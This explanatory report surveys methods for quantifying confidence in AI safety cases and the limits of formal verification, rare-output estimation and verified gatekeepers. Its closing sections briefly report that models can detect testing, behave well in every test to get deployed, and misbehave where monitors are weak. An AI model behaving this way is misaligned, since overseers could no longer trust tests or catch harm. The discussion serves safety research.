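Independent evidence reduces the uncommitted mass, and each doubtful step up the argument increases it. Researchers are still developing such methods. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use a related calculus, subjective logic, in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They attach belief, disbelief and uncertainty to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and require a separate justification for each step between them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same calculus to systems in operation.

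The result is only as reliable as the scores, which are invented in this example. The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent. If the engineer ran the same search twice and combined the two results, belief would rise from 0.6 to 0.84 without any new information. Herd and colleagues use an averaging rule when sources depend on each other.

Reducing confidence to a single number can also remove the separate value for "unknown". Subjective logic calculates this number by adding a share of the uncommitted mass, often half, to the belief. With half added, the last row of the table becomes 0.76, and a claim with no evidence gets 0.5.

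Counting proofs as evidence is worse. Subjective logic can calculate belief from r favorable and s unfavorable observations, usually as r / (r + s + 2). With 9,400 proofs and no counterexamples, belief is 99.98%, and the 600 unknowns don't appear in the formula. If the engineer had divided the same domain into 100 larger boxes and proved 94, belief would be 97.9%. The formula suits repeated observations of the same kind, but the proved boxes are not a random sample.

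A tool from the research institute fortiss uses a similar count. In the example in its paper *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the tool labels the main goal "15/29" because the engineer has ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters (possible reasons to doubt the argument), and it calculates belief from such counts. The label is a fair measure of progress, but any one of the 14 remaining defeaters, if true, could be enough to make the system unsafe.

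### Counterexamples from NASA

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that calculations of this kind work. They examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Six of the techniques used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer.

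Graydon and Holloway reproduced each example, then changed the argument but kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on odd settings. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an example that was a poor starting point.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and formal verification results support the claims that 20 of them have been eliminated. The table shows confidence, calculated with a Dempster-Shafer technique, in the main claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazard.

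| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence is good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One verification result points strongly the other way | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| All evidence is good, but the operating record is bad | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| One bad verification result, with the other 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row, belief in one verification result falls from 0.8 to 0.05, yet belief in the main claim falls by less than four points. The second and fourth rows describe the same system and evidence, and differ only in how the engineers counted the hazards. With 10,000 boxes instead of 21 hazards, a counterexample in one box might hardly change the total.

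Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. A third technique modeled two systems identically, although one carried 100,000 times the risk of the other, because it handled the frequency of failures separately from their severity.

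Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques for expressing confidence in an argument as a number was accurate. In an experiment on one technique, 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' assessments by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students' own assessments varied when they repeated them. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to tune the technique and to test it.

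The counterexamples may be rare, and the techniques may be accurate in ordinary cases. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but say that showing it would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

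### Checking soundness first

The most detailed reply is *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), by Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0. The paper attributes most of the counterexamples to using a single calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their method, assessors first check the logic and deal with the defeaters, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes.

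The bad verification result would then never enter the calculation, because the assessors would not accept that the hazard had been eliminated. The main claim would therefore be unsupported. The incomplete hazard list would fail the same check. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence that the list is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the result is 76.5%, and with 0.1% it is 0.09%.

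This answers the counterexamples, but most of the protection comes from the soundness check. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their own formulas, like most others, give results that change little when one sub-claim among many is weak. They also support their method with reasoning and reworked examples, not the kind of studies Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Checking soundness first means that the claim about every input gets no confidence figure while the 600 boxes leave part of it unsupported. If the engineer accepts the boxes as a residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby allow numerical confidence that the doubt will have no impact.

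### Weight of evidence

The soundness check includes deciding whether each piece of evidence is strong enough. A high probability after seeing the evidence doesn't settle this, because the claim may have been likely from the start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore looks at how far the evidence moves the probability. One of its measures bears the name of the economist John Maynard Keynes:

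log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability after it. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe two measures based on the likelihood ratio L. I. J. Good's measure is the logarithm of L, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is (L − 1)/(L + 1), which runs from −1 to 1.

In the earlier example, an unknown verdict from a weak verifier combined with a failed search by a strong attack had an L of 8. The table uses natural logarithms to show how that evidence changes the confidence of two reviewers with different priors.

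| Probability before | Probability after | Keynes | Good | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.6% | 0.09 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 47.1% | 1.55 | 2.08 | 0.78 |

The first reviewer ends up nearly certain, mostly because of their prior. The Keynes measure shows this, but it gives each reviewer a different value for the same evidence. Good's measure is more useful in a published safety case because it doesn't depend on the prior.

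A second piece of evidence adds most when, even after seeing the first, we would expect it if the claim were true and be surprised by it if the claim were false. If one gradient-based attack has already failed, the failure of a similar attack therefore adds little, but the failure of a search that works differently adds more.

Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much weight is enough. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby advised against putting numbers on these measures in most cases and preferred ratings such as low, medium and high.

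### A frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that if someone uses an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer can take the system offline within seven days. Its three sub-claims are that the developer detects the attack within a day, updates the safety case within five more days, and shuts the system down within one more day.

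The argument has two defeaters: attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Until the developer resolves both, any confidence figure for the claim is meaningless.

The paper proposes a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first, and only the order of the scores is meaningful. To calculate it, the paper adds the probability that the defeater is right to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. With illustrative inputs, the defeater about detection scores 1.38 and the one about shutdown scores 0.85, so the developer should start with detection.

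Residual doubts are harder to handle. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee every new type of attack, but the monitoring might miss one. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate the risk from unforeseen attacks. The engineer with 600 unresolved boxes has an easier task, because tests can target those boxes.

The paper calculates confidence in the seven-day claim from seven inputs, one for the evidence behind each sub-claim and four for side-claims. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying the inputs gives 0.17. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubt in each input, gives zero. Reaching 95% by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each input, and a full safety case has many more than seven inputs.

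The paper tried getting the inputs from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which played experts and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters were to be right, and over ten runs each estimate had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points. But estimates can be consistent and still wrong, since, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always answered "medium" would also be repeatable.

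### The choice of formula

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both methods give very low results for any large argument, almost regardless of its structure. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula based on how the sub-claims are related. The table shows what their formulas give for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

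| Formula | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | nothing known about how the sub-claims are related | 55% |
| Multiply the confidences | all must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Multiply along a chain | each depends on the ones before it | 76.1% |
| Take the average | each covers a separate, equally important part | 85% |
| Take the highest | one covers everything the others do | 90% |
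| Multiply the doubts | each supports the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

The chain also uses two conditional confidences, 89% and 95%. The chain suits the seven-day claim because each step in that claim assumes the previous one succeeded.

Averaging confidence across the parts of a partly proved property can overstate confidence in the whole. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure of the 9,400 proofs and 50% sure that the other 600 boxes contain no violations. Weighting by the number of boxes gives 0.94 × 99% + 0.06 × 50% = 96.1%. But the claim about every input needs both parts to be true, so its probability can't be above 50%. An average makes sense for a claim about the next input, which falls in only one of the two parts, and each part should then be weighted by how often inputs fall in it during use. Bloomfield and Rushby weight each part by its share of the total concern. After a sound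 verifier has run, nearly all the concern is in the 600 boxes, so the average would be close to 50%.

Weights also matter when someone divides the argument differently. Two equally weighted sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, raises the unweighted average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, but engineers do choose how finely to divide an argument. If the ten share the original sub-claim's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

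### Numbers to rely on and numbers for ranking

A safety case can give a figure by itself if data could show the figure to be wrong. The counts of proved, violated and unresolved boxes meet this standard, as do the success rates of a verifier and an attack on problems with known answers. A limit on risk calculated from random tests also meets it if the author states the confidence level and where the tests came from.

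Confidence in a whole argument, calculated from expert judgments, doesn't meet that standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* concludes that such figures are mainly useful for comparing arguments and trying out changes. Bloomfield and Rushby also use them to compare arguments, and to decide where more effort is worthwhile. For example, if a calculation shows that better evidence about detection raises confidence more than better evidence about shutdown, a reader can learn from the comparison without believing either total. Dempster-Shafer belief has the same limits and uses.

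Many practitioners are skeptical of these numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a 2025 study in which Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The study did not test whether the methods are accurate.

Even a rough confidence figure can show whether doubt about the argument matters more than the risk the argument estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

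R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the probability that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. For the unresolved boxes, 3,000 clean tests gave a limit of 0.0002 per input. If the tests turn out to be unrepresentative, the proofs still limit the risk to 0.2. With 95% confidence in the test argument, the overall limit is about 0.01, or 50 times the figure from the tests. Reducing it to 0.0004 would take 99.9% confidence, which expert judgment can hardly support. A backup that kept the risk below 0.001 even if the test argument failed would bring the limit down to 0.00024 with the original 95%.

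## Would rising unknown rates undermine proof-based safety claims for advanced AI?

Exact verification scales badly, so verifiers may return "unknown" more often on larger networks. How much that would weaken a safety claim depends on the claim. A claim that a model is safe on every input remains unproved if even one input region is unresolved, so it hardly matters whether the unknown rate is 1% or 99%. A claim that sets an upper bound on risk gets weaker as the unresolved region grows. A claim that rests on a small verified component around the model doesn't depend on verifying the model itself.

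For advanced AI, nobody has written down the property that a verifier would have to check, which is often a bigger obstacle than the unknown rate.

### What a rising rate costs

Suppose a sound verifier leaves a share r of the inputs in use unresolved. The risk of failure per input is then at most r. If there are no failures in 3,000 random tests on the unresolved inputs, that limit falls to r × 3/3,000, or r/1,000.

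| Unresolved share of inputs in use (r) | Claim about every input | Risk limit from proofs alone | Risk limit with 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | proved | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | open | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 20% | open | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 90% | open | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 100% | open | 1 | 0.001 |

The last row gives the limit from testing alone. Adding proofs makes that limit a hundred times lower when 1% of inputs are unresolved and five times lower when 20% are, but only 10% lower when 90% are. So most of the benefit is lost long before the unknown rate reaches 100%.

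Testing alone is a poor substitute for proof when a system is widely used. At a billion requests a day, an upper limit of 0.001 on the violation rate still allows up to a million violations a day. Showing that there is at most one a day on average would take about three billion tests without a violation, and even those would provide little evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their own inputs.

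For the robots that Corsi and colleagues built, a safety claim can avoid the large model's unknown rate because the verification covers every list of numbers that the model could send to the small safety module. Replacing the large model with one ten times the size would add no unknowns, as long as the new model sent the same kind of list. The module itself can still have unknowns, and it protects only against harms that it can detect and block.

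### Harm without a formula

A verifier can check the property "the network never advises 'clear of conflict' here", but nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer doesn't help anyone cause harm". Without a formula, there is no query to run and no unknown result to log. A system can therefore have a low unknown rate because nobody has tried to verify the properties that matter most.

Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so even the definition of misinformation is unclear. A developer with a good definition would still have to predict what people will do with a chatbot's answer.

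Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the mathematical model it uses. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some effects take years. The starting data are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

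Engineers do use formal verification in demanding projects, but for narrower claims. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, they used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover short circuits or the landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

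The proof also may not describe the system a person is using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't check that the model answering is the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections.

In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that it criticizes a more ambitious proposal than the one its targets made. Ensuring that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. The synthesizer could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers can write that property down. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but a new one would not be on the list. A narrower property is easier to verify, but the proof then covers less of the possible harm.

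### Why nobody can check every prompt

Even with a perfect formula for harm, the number of possible prompts would be a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for black-box verifiers, which run a model on chosen inputs and see only the outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) allows roughly Vⁿ sequences of up to n tokens, and in the worst case a sound black-box verifier needs a number of runs proportional to Vⁿ.

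A verifier that relies only on a model's outputs has to check every sequence to be sound. Suppose it returns "proved" after running a model on every sequence except one. A second model could give the same answers on all of those sequences and a harmful answer on the last one. The verifier would get the same outputs and wrongly return "proved" for the second model.

A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens. Running them all at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10³⁰ years.

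The bound doesn't apply to verifiers that read a network's weights, such as those using interval arithmetic, which covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that verification can be tractable on structured domains, where a short rule describes the allowed inputs. For example, a banking assistant might accept only requests of the form "transfer this amount to this account". An automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads, can recognize that format however many digits the amount has.

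If a second automaton describes the model's behavior, a verifier can run the two in step and check every pair of states they can reach together. If one has 20 states and the other has 1,000, there are at most 20,000 pairs, however long the prompt is.

The hard part is turning a transformer, the usual design for language models, into an automaton. Agarwal and colleagues show how to do this in theory for a one-layer transformer. They rewrite it as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals, then fit an automaton to a table of its outputs on short strings. The table needs a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and a maximum length of two, it would have about 2.3 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 5 × 10¹⁸ entries. They have not tried the method on a real-world transformer.

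The automaton also usually only approximates the model, so a proof about the automaton can miss rare harms. Agarwal and colleagues measure the gap between two systems by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each string. If that total is 0.01, the model could still produce a forbidden output up to 0.5% of the time even though the automaton never does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

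In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research program called guaranteed safe AI, which tries to deal with these problems directly. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

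The program's goal is quantitative guarantees, so a proof may show that the probability of harm is below a stated limit. Dickson interprets its supporters as promising zero failure rates. He says using formal models for rough estimates would be much more reasonable, though less valuable. The two sides disagree more about claims covering every input than about limits on risk, which can allow for some unknowns.

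A risk limit still depends on the world model. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out the way a catastrophe would happen, and nothing else limits the risk in that case, the overall limit is about 1%, however strong the proof is.

Supporters of the program also propose verified gatekeepers. In one design, a powerful model suggests an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. A much smaller program checks the proof and blocks any action without a valid one. The powerful model doesn't need to be trustworthy or verifiable, because the check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

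A gatekeeper blocks any action whose verdict is unknown. If doing nothing is safe, a rising unknown rate makes the system less useful but no less safe. The loss can be large. If the model has an independent 1% chance of failing to find a proof for each acceptable action, a plan with 100 such actions has a 37% chance of getting through without a block. At a 5% failure rate, the chance is 0.6%. For a system that can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight, blocking an action also creates a risk.

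The program's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop working after a set time. These devices are much simpler than the AI models they would restrain, so proving their properties is the most promising use of proof here. The developer still has to show that the real device matches the proof and that the model cannot get around the device.

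### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now write proofs of hard theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. This helps most with the software around a model. Until recently, proving that a gatekeeper or a sandbox has no bugs took so much expert labor that few developers tried. An AI system could now do much of that work, and nobody would have to trust it, because a checker such as Lean would catch any invalid step. The same approach could turn some unknown verdicts about networks into proofs and supply the checkable proofs that most neural network verifiers don't produce.

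However, some unknowns will remain no matter how good proof search becomes. If a network violates a property, no valid proof of the property exists. Some true properties may also have no short proof. Deciding whether a network has a violation is NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check once someone has found it. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt, the shortest proofs that no counterexample exists will, for some safe networks, grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

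Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't settle whether the specification is right. Dickson already accepted in 2024 that AI would help prove theorems, and thought the main difficulties were modeling the world and specifying harm. AI systems may help with those too, but Lean can't check whether a formula captures what people mean by harm. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

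### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Understanding how a network works can sometimes make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

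Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These networks give each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copy the number with the most weight.

This explanation made shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues proved that a network gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only those takes far less work. Even shorter proofs group the simpler sequences and assume the worst case for each group.

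| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Check groups of them | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check groups, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the work of the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Making it 16 times shorter lowers that accuracy by another 25 points. These proofs count a sequence as wrong unless they show it is right, just as certified accuracy does. The gap between 99.92% and 70.2% therefore consists of unknowns, which come from the choice of proof, since the networks are the same in every row.

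Longer or deeper networks make the worst-case assumptions much more costly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) expresses the problem as a limit on the error after each layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error.

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error after ten layers is about 10, or a thousand times the error each layer adds. In a real network many of these errors cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless it shows why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation.

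Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate such proofs automatically. The method uses a crosscoder, a network trained to describe what happens in all the layers of another network with one set of features. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within single layers of one type, but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

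The proof is tighter when a single feature accounts for most of the input to each neuron. The researchers made some progress toward this by changing how they trained the crosscoder, which raised the largest feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the model they tested, and people use them for far more than simple stories.

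A compact proof of average accuracy also wouldn't rule out rare catastrophes. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.31% may be wrong on 4.69% of inputs, and the proof doesn't show how serious those errors are.

### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with assumptions about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is developing this approach. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would use a formal explanation of a network to estimate the probability of a given kind of output. The explanation could be as large as the network, and no human would need to understand it.

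In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested some early methods for estimating how often random text of a given type makes a model choose a particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

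One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the search. If a type of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, each hit counts as one-thousandth of a hit. The other family extrapolates from the model's internal activity. One of its methods splits the activity recorded in each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent.

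Both families of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output, so it can fail for the same reason as an attack. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in extrapolation, which doesn't need such an input.

The two families of methods tend to err in opposite directions, so their errors affect a safety case differently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the output is impossible. The extrapolation method with the artificial runs tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because its two parts are not really independent.

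Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token and makes new variations of them for the next stage. Its estimates were less biased than those of the extrapolation method, but they note that someone auditing a system for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates.

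The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used shows how much this choice can matter. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

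ARC reported a stronger result, though for simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarizes *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which describes a method for calculating how a probability distribution changes as it passes through a network's layers, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. In some cases it also estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%.

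These networks were untrained, with random weights. The method relies on that randomness and would miss patterns that training creates. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that nobody can yet analyze how a model such as GPT-5.6 works and use that to predict how often it solves simple random math problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

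None of these estimates comes with a guarantee like the one from 3,000 clean random tests. For now, a developer could use them to decide which rare outputs to investigate first. Before using one as a risk limit in a safety case, the developer would need evidence that the method works on trained models of similar size and for harmful behavior that is harder to define than a single token.

### What frontier safety cases rest on

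*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes three types of safety argument for the most capable models. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The paper's example is an inability argument about cyberattacks, with two claims. The first is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new types of attack. Both claims are about what people could do with the model, so a proof about its weights could not settle either claim by itself.

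Christiano sorts most current research on keeping advanced AI under control into three kinds: influencing what a model learns in training, monitoring and restricting it so that it can't do serious harm, and detecting misbehavior through tests or by studying its internal workings. He warns that current models can detect when someone is testing them, so a model with the goal of being deployed could behave well in every test.

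None of these approaches depends on a formal proof about a model's weights, and the tools to produce one don't yet exist. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe verifying an entire language model as a future goal, and their proofs cover one layer at a time, even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A rise in unknown rates would therefore do little to weaken current frontier safety cases, which don't rely on such proofs, but it would make it less likely that proofs about weights will soon replace the tests.

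Ladner and Althoff also show why developers should be careful with evidence from inside a model. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler network trained to imitate part of it. In one example, the simpler network's most active features were about growing a pathogen, so an auditor would have blocked the request. After someone replaced a word with a synonym, the most active features were about workplace culture instead, and the auditor would have let the request through.

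Without proofs, developers rely heavily on monitoring to catch what their tests miss, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor. Christiano writes that even optimists about monitoring and control usually expect these methods to fail eventually, once humans can no longer recognize malicious behavior even if someone points it out.

A model that can tell what a monitor looks for may also misbehave mainly where the monitor is weak, so multiplying the model's and the monitor's failure probabilities would understate the risk. A proof-checking gatekeeper is less exposed to this problem because it stops every action that lacks a valid proof, whereas a monitor has to recognize a bad action to stop it. But the gatekeeper protects only against harms that someone has managed to specify.
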